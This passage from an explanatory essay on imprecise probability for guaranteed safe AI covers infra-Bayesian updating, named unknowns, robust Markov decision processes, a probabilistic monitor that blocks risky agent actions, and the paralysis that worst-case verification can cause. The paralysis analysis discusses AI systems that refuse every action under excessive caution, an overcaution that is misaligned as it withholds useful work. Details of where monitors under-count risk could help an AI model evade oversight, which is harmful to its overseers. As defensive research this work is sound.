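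Their version of the rule can also lead to a guaranteed loss. When the agent considers a bet on heads, the rule raises the lower probability of heads, and it does the same for tails. After three heads and one tail, these lower probabilities are about 0.74 for heads and 0.72 for tails. An agent would therefore pay 0.60 for a ticket on each side, spending 1.20 on two tickets that together always pay 1. Vallinder adds that if the rule uses a fixed threshold for p(E), the order of the evidence can affect the result, and the set can become empty.

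Another option is to score the candidates instead of including or excluding each one. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2026) derives an update rule for possibility functions, which score each value of an unknown from 0 to 1, with a highest score of 1. The rule multiplies each score by the probability of the data under that value, then divides by the largest result. If M1 and M2 both start with a score of 1, M2's score falls to about 0.12 after 106 harmless trials. The rule can therefore learn when it starts from complete ignorance, but a gatekeeper still needs a threshold below which it can ignore M2.

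### A preference that reverses

Another of Ellsberg's urns holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. An agent can choose between a ticket that pays 1 if the ball drawn is black or yellow and a ticket that pays 1 if it is red or yellow. Let q be the probability of black, which lies between 0 and 2/3. Before the draw, the "black or yellow" ticket has an expected payoff of exactly 2/3. The "red or yellow" ticket has an expected payoff of 1 − q, which is 1/3 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls. An agent using the maximin rule therefore chooses "black or yellow".

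Someone now draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The first ticket has become a bet on black, and the second a bet on red. Conditioning every member gives

P(black | not yellow) = q / (1/3 + q), which ranges from 0 to 2/3

P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + q), which ranges from 1/3 to 1

Black is now worth 0 and red 1/3, so the agent wants to switch. If the ball had been yellow, both tickets would have won and the agent would have had no reason to switch. So it knew before the draw that it would end up either preferring the other ticket or being indifferent between the two. Decision theorists call this dynamically inconsistent, because the plan that is best at the start stops being best as the agent follows it.

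Looking ahead solved the problem with Elga's two bets, but it isn't enough here. If switching is free, an agent that foresees the switch knows it will end up with "red or yellow" whichever ticket it picks. That guarantees it only 1/3, while keeping "black or yellow" would guarantee 2/3.

The reversal occurs because the first ticket wins on both black and yellow, so extra yellow balls offset any shortage of black ones. After the announcement, conditioning keeps the possibility that there are few black balls but discards the yellow wins that would have made up for them.

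### The infra-Bayesian update

Kosoy and Appel's update rule keeps a record of those wins. It applies to infradistributions, whose members are pairs (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a scale and b ≥ 0 is a constant. For a payoff f between 0 and 1, a member has the value

λEμ[f] + b

and the value of the infradistribution is the smallest of these over all its members. A credal set is the case in which every member has λ = 1 and b = 0. The full definition also includes every further pair that would never lower any of these minimums. Two infradistributions are then equal exactly when they give every payoff the same value.

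Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent that uses this rule. Let L equal 1 for outcomes that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and let g be the payoff the agent would have received in the excluded branches. The first step is

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λEμ[(1 − L)g])

The term λμL keeps only the outcomes that fit the observation and does not scale their weights back up, so a member that gave the observation a low probability has less influence on later choices. The second term adds the expected payoff of the excluded outcomes to b.

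The second step is renormalisation. Let c₀ and c₁ be the values that the new set gives to a constant payoff of 0 and a constant payoff of 1. Each pair (m, b), where m now stands for λμL, becomes

( m / (c₁ − c₀), (b − c₀) / (c₁ − c₀) )

so that 0 is again worth 0 and 1 is worth 1. This shifts and rescales the values of all options equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. It fails if c₁ = c₀, much as Bayes' rule fails for an event of probability zero. With only one distribution, the two steps together reduce to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four two-option bandit problems, where their agent's results coincided exactly with those of a Bayesian agent. They also note that, because the first step is linear, a program only has to update the extreme points of the set.

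For the urn, L excludes yellow, and g = 1 because both tickets win on yellow. The member with probability q of black now has a weight of 1/3 on red, a weight of q on black, and a constant of 2/3 − q. Its value for each ticket is

black: q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3

red: 1/3 + (2/3 − q) = 1 − q, which is at least 1/3

Here c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 1, so renormalisation changes nothing.

| Ticket | Before the draw | After "not yellow", conditioning every member | After "not yellow", infra-Bayesian update |
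|---|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent keeps its ticket. In general, if g is what a plan yields in the excluded branches, the first step leaves the plan's value unchanged, since λEμ[Lf] + λEμ[(1 − L)f] = λEμ[f]. So the plan that is best before an observation is still best after it among plans that act as it does in the excluded branches. Gilboa and Schmeidler described an equivalent rule in 1993, in terms of preferences between actions. Kosoy and Appel's main addition was to combine it with reinforcement learning theory.

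The rule also updates the prior over hypotheses. It updates each hypothesis's set separately and multiplies that hypothesis's weight by its own c₁ − c₀. For a single distribution, c₁ − c₀ is the probability of the observation, as in Bayes' rule. In general, it measures how much the value under that hypothesis still depends on what happens next. A hypothesis under which all available actions now have the same value no longer affects the choice between them. That makes sense for an agent, which has to choose an action, but a verifier still has to count the harm that such a hypothesis predicts.

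A drawback of this rule is that the agent's beliefs now depend on what it wants. Suppose a second agent has to choose between plain tickets on red and on black, neither of which pays anything on yellow. For this agent g = 0, and after the announcement the rule gives red a value of 1 and black a value of 0. The two agents started with the same set and heard the same announcement, but they rank red and black in opposite ways because their tickets would have paid different amounts on yellow.

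The first agent now values every payoff as if it knew that all 60 of the other balls were black, although it has no evidence for that. It does so because an urn without yellow balls was the worst case for a ticket that wins on yellow. If the urn contains no black balls, the agent is keeping a ticket that is certain to lose.

### Fresh bounds after each observation

A verifier could use either rule to issue a new bound after every observation, but the bounds would mean different things. Conditioning every distribution in the set bounds the probability of harm given what has happened so far. The infra-Bayesian rule bounds the harm from the complete plan, including branches that are no longer possible.

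Suppose the gatekeeper's designers plan to test the action n times where failures hurt nobody, and then to use it once if every test is harmless. Under M2, the probability that this plan causes harm is

0.98ⁿ × 0.02

which falls below 0.001 at n = 149. The plan passes at that point, although M2 is still in the set and nobody has given it a prior weight. Its scale has fallen to about 0.05, so the infra-Bayesian rule avoids the inertia that kept the conditioned bound at 0.02. But if M2 is true and all 149 tests happen to be harmless, the action still has a harm probability of 0.02, twenty times the limit. The plan meets the limit because the tests would usually have exposed the danger, which is little comfort to the people affected when they didn't.

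Conditioning gives the stricter guarantee. If the probability of harm is within the limit after every possible observation, under every distribution in the set, it was also within the limit at the start, because the initial probability is an average of the later ones. The reverse doesn't hold, so a verifier that conditions may approve a plan and then reject its continuation after a foreseen observation. Dilation can even make it reject the continuation after every possible observation. Switching to a backup policy at that point might leave the system worse off than continuing would.

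If the specification limits the total risk of a deployment, the most consistent approach is to verify a complete policy at the start and treat observations as inputs to it. A verifier that issues new bounds during deployment must include the risk in branches already ruled out, which b records. It should compare the total with the limit before renormalising, because renormalising preserves the ranking of options but not the size of the risk. If the specification instead limits the risk to whoever is exposed at each moment, conditioning is the appropriate rule, and the designers must accept its wider intervals or justify a narrower starting set. Neither rule can restore a true distribution that the original set left out, so run-time monitoring remains a separate task.

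The infra-Bayesian rule also makes auditing harder. In guaranteed safe AI, people can normally check the world model without the safety specification. After an infra-Bayesian update, the constants in the model depend on the specification and on what the policy would have done in other branches. If regulators change the definition of harm during a deployment, the old constants no longer apply. The verifier has to start again from the original set and reprocess the whole record with the new definition, so it must keep both as well as the latest model.

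## Combining sets of distributions across components and over time

Engineers build a large world model from smaller models of its parts, so a verifier has to work out what bounds on the parts imply for the whole. With single distributions, this requires the probability that each part fails and how the failures depend on each other. If the parts are described by credal sets, the verifier also has to establish whether two unknown probabilities are the same quantity, because this can determine whether the final bound is useful.

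### What two components have in common

Suppose a tank has a relief valve and a feed valve. Each jams with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and the pressure becomes dangerous if the relief valve jams and the feed valve does not.

If the valves come from the same batch, they may share one unknown probability p of jamming. If they also jam independently given p, the probability of danger is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, at p = 0.5. If they jam independently but have separate unknown probabilities p and q, the probability of danger is p(1 − q), which can reach 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If nobody knows how the failures depend on each other, the upper bound rises to 0.9. The probability of danger reaches this bound when the relief valve jams with probability 0.9 and the feed valve jams only when the relief valve doesn't. It can't be higher, because danger requires the relief valve to jam.

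| Assumption | Worst case for "relief valve jams, feed valve works" | Worst case for "exactly one valve jams" |
|---|---|---|
| One shared probability, independent failures | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Separate probabilities, independent failures | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Feed valve's probability chosen after the relief valve's result | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Unknown dependence | 0.9 | 1 |

Unlike two separate intervals, a credal set over the joint outcomes of both valves can record that the valves share p. If separate teams model the relief valve and the feed valve, and each passes on only the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, whoever combines the models has to use 0.81 or 0.9, even if both teams knew that the valves came from the same batch.

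### Choosing before or after chance

The values 0.82 and 0.9 for "exactly one valve jams" differ because of what the adversary knows when it chooses. If it can see whether the relief valve has jammed, it can set the feed valve's jam probability to 0.1 after a jam and 0.9 otherwise, which gives 0.9. The effect is larger with a fair coin. An adversary who must name a side before the toss matches the coin half the time, whichever side it names, while one who sees the result first can match it always or never.

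This causes trouble for the convex-powerset construction, a standard way for computer scientists to combine chance with unknown choices. Each step of a program takes an input and returns a convex set of distributions over outputs. To join two steps, the construction combines a distribution from the first step's set with any member of the second step's set for each possible intermediate result. The member can differ between results, so the second choice can depend on the first outcome. The probability that the choice matches the coin can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1 if the program tosses the coin first, but is exactly 1/2 if it makes the choice first.

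If two steps in a model don't use each other's results, a modeller would expect their order not to matter. Computer scientists call this property commutativity. Without it, engineers can't safely draw a world model as a diagram of connected boxes, because the diagram doesn't specify which of two unconnected boxes comes first.

Changing the construction is not enough, as Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, show with another example. A program tosses a fair coin and makes an unknown choice between two colours. After heads the choice is between red and green, and after tails it is between red and blue. If one unknown choice covers both cases, the outcome is certain to be red, or is green or blue with equal probability, or is some mixture of these. If each case has its own unknown choice, an even chance of red and blue is also possible. The two programs have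 different credal sets, yet a series of apparently harmless steps turns the first into the second:

1. The program makes the unknown choice, then tosses the coin.
2. Swap the two, since neither uses the other's result.
3. Move the choice into both the heads branch and the tails branch, since it happens either way.
4. Rename the variable that stores the choice in the tails branch, since the names of local variables don't matter.
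5. Add an unused copy of the other branch's choice to each branch.
6. Move both choices back out, ahead of the toss.

The program now makes two separate unknown choices. Any theory that allows all six steps has to treat the programs as equal, so it can't distinguish one shared unknown choice from two separate ones. If the theory also allows swapping the two results of an unknown choice, which seems reasonable when nothing distinguishes them, then every unknown choice is equivalent to a fair coin toss and no Knightian uncertainty remains.

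### Named unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton's solution is to give each unknown choice a permanent name. At step 4, someone can rename the variable in the tails branch but not the unknown behind it, so both branches still depend on the same unknown. If A is the set of names, each with two possible settings, and X is the set of outcomes, a program is a function

2ᴬ → D(X)

that gives a probability distribution over X for every way of setting the names. The adversary fixes all the settings before the program runs, and therefore can't respond to chance. Taking every mixture of the resulting distributions gives back a credal set. When two programs have no names in common, joining them in either order gives the same result.

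Liell-Cock and Staton prove that this way of joining programs never gives a larger credal set than the convex-powerset construction, and sometimes gives a smaller one. They also prove that the names are necessary, because their theory can't treat any more programs as equal without confusing different credal sets or giving up some of its rules for combining programs.

A name can also have more than two settings. Suppose a name for p has nine settings, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. The worst case is 0.25 if both valves use the same name and 0.81 if each valve has its own. Giving two names to one unknown makes the verifier too strict. Giving two unknowns the same name is more serious, because the verifier can then approve a dangerous system. Auditors should therefore check most carefully the names that appear in more than one part of the model.

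In March 2024, ARIA held a meeting in Birmingham to plan the mathematics of its modelling language, and named unknowns were among the topics. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) describes them as a tractable direction, but leaves open how to implement the names, which programs to treat as equal, and whether the approach would help in practice. The theorem about equal programs answers much of the question of which programs to treat as equal. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) addressed implementation in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* by building a working language inside Haskell.

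The compiler turns a program into a network of yes-or-no tests called a binary decision diagram. A coin with a known probability becomes a test with a fixed weight, and an unknown choice becomes a test whose weight stays open until someone asks for a bound. If a programmer joins two parts that use the same name for an unknown choice, the compiler stops with an error to prevent an accidental link. The programmer can rename one of the choices, or make the choice once and pass the result to both parts.

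In one example, a robot needs two successful moves to cross a road, and each move succeeds with probability between 0.6 and 0.9. If the moves have separate names, so that their probabilities can differ, the probability of crossing in two moves lies between 0.36 and 0.81. The program finds these bounds by trying all four combinations of the extreme values, 0.6 and 0.9. The number of combinations doubles with each extra unknown, and no method is likely to be fast in every case, because computing exact bounds is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle.

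The language offers two faster methods. One adjusts the unknowns step by step to make the result worse, but it can stop before reaching the worst case, so a verifier can't rely on it. The other, interval arithmetic, takes a single pass and never gives an upper bound that is too low, but it can treat two uses of the same name as separate unknowns. Suppose the program with one shared colour choice has a payoff of 0 for red, 10 for green and −10 for blue. Its expected payoff is 0 whatever the choice, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −5 to 5.

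The language's built-in interval can also understate the worst case when parts share an unknown. It represents "between 0.1 and 0.9" as an unknown choice between a coin with probability 0.1 and a coin with probability 0.9, which is enough when the unknown affects only one event. But if a modeller makes the choice once and uses it for both valves, the probability of danger is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in both cases and in every mixture of the two cases. The true worst case is 0.25, when both valves have a probability of 0.5. More settings reduce this error but may not remove it. With 0.1, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.9, for example, the bound is about 0.233. A verifier that represents a continuous unknown by a list of settings therefore has to add a margin for the values in between.

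### One valve used twice

The same distinction arises when a single component operates repeatedly. Suppose the tank has one valve, and the danger is that it jams on the first use and opens on the second, releasing all the gas that has built up. The worst-case probability of this is again 0.25 if the valve's probability of jamming is fixed, but 0.81 if it can change between uses.

The right figure depends on the valve. A manufacturing defect may stay the same for years, while dirt or operators' habits may change from one use to the next. The ratio between the bounds also grows quickly with time. If an accident requires the valve to jam and then open, and this sequence must occur ten times in a row, the worst-case probability is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million, when the probability of jamming is fixed. When it can change, the worst case is 0.81¹⁰, or about 0.12. At a limit of 0.001, the verifier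 would accept the first model and reject the second, both by a wide margin.

### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman equation

The usual model for a system that acts over many steps is a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, these probabilities are not known exactly but belong to a set 𝒫. The set is rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state s and action a:

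𝒫 = the product of 𝒫(s, a), over all s and a

The adversary's choice at one state and action then never restricts its choice at another. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui showed how to find the best worst-case value in such a model. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × min Σ P(s′)V(s′) ]

where the minimum is over P in 𝒫(s, a), the sum is over next states s′, R is the immediate reward, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

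To check a fixed policy π over a limited number of steps, a verifier can use a simpler version. Let U(s) be the worst-case probability of harm starting from state s, with U = 1 where harm has occurred and U = 0 where the process has ended safely. Everywhere else,

U(s) = max Σ P(s′)U(s′), over P in 𝒫(s, π(s))

The verifier works backwards for the valve. After one jam, the worst-case probability that the valve opens next time is 0.9. Before the first use, the worst case is a 0.9 probability of a jam followed by a 0.9 probability that the valve opens, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

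The model can't produce 0.25, even if the adversary has to make each choice once and for all. Detecting the dangerous sequence requires a state that records whether the valve has already jammed, so the two uses start from different states, and a rectangular set allows a different p in each. Suilen, Badings and colleagues explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) that Iyengar proved the robust value of a rectangular model is the same whether or not the adversary must repeat its choice when the process returns to the same state and action. To get 0.25, the modeller has to link the probabilities at different states.

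The equation is tractable because each calculation involves only one state and one action. If engineers give an interval for each transition probability, the calculation needs little more than sorting. Suppose an action can lead to three states, with worst-case harm probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the intervals for reaching them are 0.1 to 0.4, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.7. The lower limits add up to 0.5, leaving 0.5 to distribute. The algorithm adds 0.3 to the worst state, which brings it to its upper limit, and the remaining 0.2 to the next worst. The worst-case probability of harm is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. In the discounted version, each pass over the states shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 passes are enough to reduce the error a hundredfold. PRISM and Storm, two established model-checking programs, already include algorithms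 of this kind.

If the true set of models links the transition probabilities at different states, a verifier can replace it with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. This is a sound over-approximation, so a policy that passes verification is safe for every model in the original set, but some safe policies may not pass.

A rectangular set also rules out learning about a fixed unknown. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example that amounts to an agent repeatedly returning to a fork in the road. One road always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. The agent can pick a road at random, see what happens, and then take the right road every time. With γ = 0.9, this plan is worth about 4.3 in the worst case. In the rectangular version, the adversary can make both roads lead to nothing, so the worst-case value of every plan is 0. This bound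 is still correct, but it leaves out the fact that one road is good.

### Why linked states make verification hard

With linked states, the choice that is worst at one state may not be worst at another. For the valve with a fixed p, the adversary would choose p = 0.9 on the first use and p = 0.1 on the second, but p must be the same for both, so it chooses 0.5. A calculation that handles one state at a time can't find this value. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes the same point about the discounted problem, where the step that shrinks the error on each pass has no counterpart for non-rectangular sets.

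Finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard for general convex sets. Grand-Clément proves this using an example in which the agent makes no decisions. A traveller moves among n towns along one-way roads, and an adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and so must those on the roads into it. Because of the second condition, the adversary cannot choose the probabilities for each town independently. The traveller receives a reward of 1 at the start and on every return to the home town, so the adversary tries to make returns rare. With discount factor γ, the total reward is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and the adversary can achieve this minimum if and only if some route visits every town once before returning home. Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust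 MDPs* (2026), even an approximate answer is NP-hard to compute when the set has no special structure.

This is a more serious obstacle for guaranteed safe AI than the hardness results for robust bandits, because checking a bound is hard here, not just searching for the best option. A more capable AI system may not solve the problem, because some true bounds of this kind have no proof short enough to check quickly unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

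A short list of complete models, like the gatekeeper's M1 and M2, is easier to handle because a verifier can evaluate a fixed policy in each one. But 20 components with two candidate models each give about a million combinations. A set can also link the actions available at one state while keeping different states separate. Suilen and colleagues show that the result then depends on whether the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing, as with the coin. In their example, the agent's expected reward is 75 if the adversary chooses without seeing the action and 55 if it sees the action first. Such sets are less pessimistic than fully rectangular ones, but *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that the associated problems become harder.

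Designing the set more cleverly also has limited benefit. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) studies which sets allow a solution by an equation like Bellman's. Some of these sets are not rectangular, but they give essentially the same assessment of a policy's performance as rectangular ones. This is because such an equation works when a single model in the set is the worst at every state at once, so adding the missing combinations to make the set rectangular leaves the worst case unchanged. A verifier therefore needs a different method to get 0.25 instead of 0.81 for the valve, and that method may take much more computing time.

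### AI agents and unknown correlations

The bound of 0.81 still assumes that the valves jam independently once their probabilities are fixed. Such assumptions are often wrong for AI agents, which may use the same imperfect tool many times. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) presents a monitor that doesn't need them. Before an agent sends a file or takes another sensitive action, the monitor calculates an upper bound on the probability that the action would violate a security policy, and blocks the action if the bound is too high. The calculation uses bounds on the probability of each relevant fact and, by default, assumes nothing about how the facts depend on each other. For the two valves, the exact form of this calculation would give 0.9.

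In their main example, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A, merges the result with file B, and emails the combined file to an outside company. File A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9, the tool fails with probability 0.1, and file B contains sensitive data with probability 0.2. If these are independent, sensitive data remain in the redacted file with probability 0.09, and the email leaks data with probability

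0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive and B is not. The probability of a leak is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would stop the email if it used the second calculation, but not if it used the first.

The error can be much larger. If the agent runs the tool twice on the same file, assuming independence gives a 0.01 probability that both runs fail. But the second run may miss whatever the first missed, so the true probability could be 0.1. Checking each fact separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two messages have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of containing confidential information. Both pass a threshold of 0.5, but the probability that at least one contains confidential information could be as high as 0.7.

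The exact worst case is the solution of a linear program with one variable for every combination of facts, which soon becomes too large to solve while an agent waits. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts, so its size grows with the square of the number of facts. Any real joint distribution satisfies the approximation's constraints, so the approximate bound can't be lower than the exact worst case.

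They tested the monitor on command-line tasks from a benchmark called Intercode-NL2Bash and on records of AI agents using tools from another called ATBench. They compared it with Praline, an earlier method that also gives sound bounds, with random sampling that assumes independence, and with a monitor that first turns every probability into a yes or no. With a risk limit of 0.2, the results were:

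| Method | Risky actions blocked, Intercode | Risky actions blocked, ATBench | Blocks that were justified, Intercode | Blocks that were justified, ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New monitor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Sampling with independence | 60.0% | 88.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Yes-or-no facts | 71.6% | 83.5% | 98.6% | 100% |

The new monitor averaged 0.2 seconds on Intercode, compared with 1.0 for Praline, and 0.3 seconds on ATBench, compared with 7.2. It was slower than Praline on a third set of tasks, about leaks from cryptographic software, at 1.9 seconds compared with 0.3.

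In these tests, an action counted as risky if its exact worst-case probability exceeded the limit, whether or not any data would have leaked. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the probabilities at random and left out tasks too large for the exact calculation. The results show that the approximation is accurate and usually fast on small problems, but they don't measure how many real leaks it would prevent.

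Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. If two files each have a 20% chance of being sensitive and are always either both sensitive or both harmless, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 20%, but assuming independence gives 36%. In another test on Intercode, Solko-Breslin and colleagues specified that the input files were positively correlated and the redactions independent. At the same limit of 0.2, 61% of the blocks made by the monitor that assumed independence were justified, compared with 98% for the new monitor, which could use the correlation information.

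Without information about correlations, the worst-case bound tends to rise as an agent works longer and merges more data. If it combines 100 files, each with a 1% chance of being sensitive, the bound on the probability that at least one is sensitive reaches 1, because each file could be sensitive in a different 1% of cases. That probability would be about 0.63 if the files were independent and 0.01 if they were perfectly correlated. The monitor also relies on the assumption that attackers can't change the tools' failure rates. A developer can tighten the bound by specifying which facts are correlated, but if that information is wrong, the monitor may allow an action that it should have blocked.

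## What worst-case caution costs

A monitor that assumes the worst about how 100 files are related will stop an agent from sending them, whether or not any of them is sensitive. A whole safety plan can fail the same way. If a set of models is wide enough for people to believe it contains the truth, it probably also contains a model for every action in which that action is a disaster. In that case, no action passes and the AI system does nothing.

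### Paralysis

A common way to widen a single model shows how soon this happens. Start with a distribution p and admit every mixture (1 − ε)p + εq, where q can be any distribution at all. The upper probability of harm is then

U(harm) = (1 − ε) × p(harm) + ε

If p is the gatekeeper's model M1, which gives the action a harm probability of 0.0001, the action stays within the limit of 0.001 only if ε is at most about 0.0009. With ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.0101. Every other action, including doing nothing, also has a bound of at least 0.01.

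Dalrymple accepts much of this objection. He says paralysis is the most likely way for his plan to fail, in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, the page of comments he has posted on the AI Alignment Forum as davidad. But he expects some valuable tasks to remain possible. His example is robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly changing existing structures, and that talk to people only from a highly structured script. The script presumably helps because people's reactions are hard to model, and robots that can say very little give people less to react to. Dalrymple concedes that such tasks might not be enough to end what he calls the acute risk period, when humanity remains exposed to catastrophe from AI.

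Wei Dai, in a reply to davidad, doubted that uncertainty about human behaviour could separate acceptable influence from manipulation. An AI system that carries out a large task will affect the future in countless small ways. The verifier has to allow those effects and still stop the system from spreading propaganda, and Dai could not see how allowing for a wide range of possible human behaviour would achieve both. Joe Collman similarly thought that some simple restrictions on an AI system's outputs might guarantee safety if taken to an extreme, but expected that the system would do nothing useful by then.

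Caution does save some modelling work. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation of Dalrymple's early ideas, argue that the world model doesn't need advanced physics, because a policy that passes verification will stay away from risky physics experiments. This argument works for particle colliders if every useful policy can avoid them, but it rarely works for human behaviour, because few useful policies can avoid people.

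The set also has to keep some ordinary probabilities. Random motion could in principle carry all the air molecules in a room to one side, and only a probability distribution makes this negligible. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* describes the plan that Dalrymple later replaced with the ARIA programme. One commenter on it understood the central hope to be that a set could keep enough probability for some useful policies to pass and enough worst-case reasoning to catch a deceptive one. The commenter thought that a toy example should exist if this was possible, and reported that Dalrymple seemed to agree.

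### Planning around a stroke

A reader of Kosoy and Appel's introduction to infra-Bayesianism objected that anyone might have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody chooses what to do by assuming they will. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent wouldn't either. It has a prior over many hypotheses, and one of them can cap the probability of a stroke at some small number. The agent would learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly, assuming the worst only about things it can't learn.

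Suppose an afternoon's work is worth 1 on an ordinary day and a call to family is worth 0.2. If a stroke is coming, the work is worth 0 and the call 0.05. An agent that puts both cases into one set without weights judges each option by its worst case, which is 0 for work and 0.05 for the call, so it chooses the call every afternoon. If the agent instead treats the stroke as a separate hypothesis with a weight of 5%, the work has an expected value of 0.95 and the call about 0.19, so it chooses work.

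This is a good answer for an agent with a prior, but it helps less with a verifier like ARIA's, which assigns no weights to its models. The verifier can keep the stroke from dominating only if its designers exclude the distributions that make a stroke likely. Medical records of millions of people would justify excluding them, but one person's own experience would not, because anyone still alive has never had a fatal stroke, however likely one was. No comparable records exist for a new kind of AI system, so any cap on the probability of a catastrophe would have to rest mainly on argument.

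### The trap bandit

The small infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built in 2026 makes it possible to measure how much reward is lost to worst-case caution. Their trap bandit has two options, or arms. One arm yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only rewards. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small probability of losing 1,000. The published figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a loss probability of 1%. At that probability, a pull of the 0.7 arm in the risky world yields 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other arm.

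All the agents use ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward. The Bayesian agents also assign a probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent considers both "safe" and "risky" possible without assigning them probabilities. A greedy agent always pulls the arm it currently values most. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. Regret here is the expected shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

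| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 99% prior on risk | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, 99% prior on risk | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, 1% prior on risk | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
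| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, 1% prior on risk | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

In a risky world, a regret of 9.6 corresponds to a single pull of the trapped arm. The infra-Bayesian agent identifies the arm with the higher reward and then avoids it, because it might be the trap. The greedy Bayesian agent with a 1% prior on risk keeps pulling the higher-reward arm. Its median regret corresponds to about 64 pulls, roughly as expected if it continued until the first catastrophe.

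This comparison favours the infra-Bayesian agent, because a prior of 1% on something that is true 99% of the time is wrong by a factor of 99. An agent that gives the risky world probability r values the better-paying arm at 0.7 − 10r, which is less than 0.3 once r exceeds 4%. A Bayesian agent with a 5% prior on risk would therefore also avoid the trap after working out which arm paid better, even though its prior would still be wrong by a factor of about 20. The experiment shows that a confident and badly mistaken prior is dangerous, but not that a moderately cautious one is.

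When only 1% of worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about a hundred times the greedy Bayesian agent's. The medians don't reflect the rare risky worlds, where the Bayesian agent's expected loss is about 600. With those worlds included, its average regret is roughly 7, still far below the infra-Bayesian agent's, which is about 40. With these payoffs, always avoiding the better-paying arm is better on average only if more than 4% of worlds are risky.

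The loss also grows with every pull. In a safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent gives up 0.4 per pull, or about 400 over 1,000 pulls. It can't discover that the world is safe, because it could only get the evidence by pulling the arm it avoids. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that its regret remains linear in the number of pulls, T. This is consistent with the robust-bandit theorems in which regret grows like √T, because those theorems measure regret against the best guaranteed value. Here that value is 0.3 per pull, which the agent achieves.

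### An agent that never switches

In another of the experiments, the probability that each arm pays 1 can change at every step, and the agent knows only the limits. Arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the lower limits. Arm 2 guarantees an average of at least 0.4, so the agent always pulls it, no matter how often arm 1 would have paid more.

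Aryal and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, since whatever sets the probabilities might make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its payoff as soon as the agent switches. This precaution is sensible against an opponent. But if the probabilities are fixed at 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, the agent loses an average of 0.3 per pull for ever, while an ordinary learner would probably notice the difference after about 50 pulls of each arm.

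The paper compares its agent with Bayesian agents that are certain of one corner of the permitted range. An agent that is certain arm 1 is better can lose up to 0.5 per pull, which happens when arm 1 pays with probability 0.3 and arm 2 with probability 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses arm 2 and can lose at most 0.3. Using a set of probabilities spares the designer from choosing a prior. But in this problem, as the paper points out, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior, the most obvious one, would also choose arm 2, because it would value the arms at 0.5 and 0.6.

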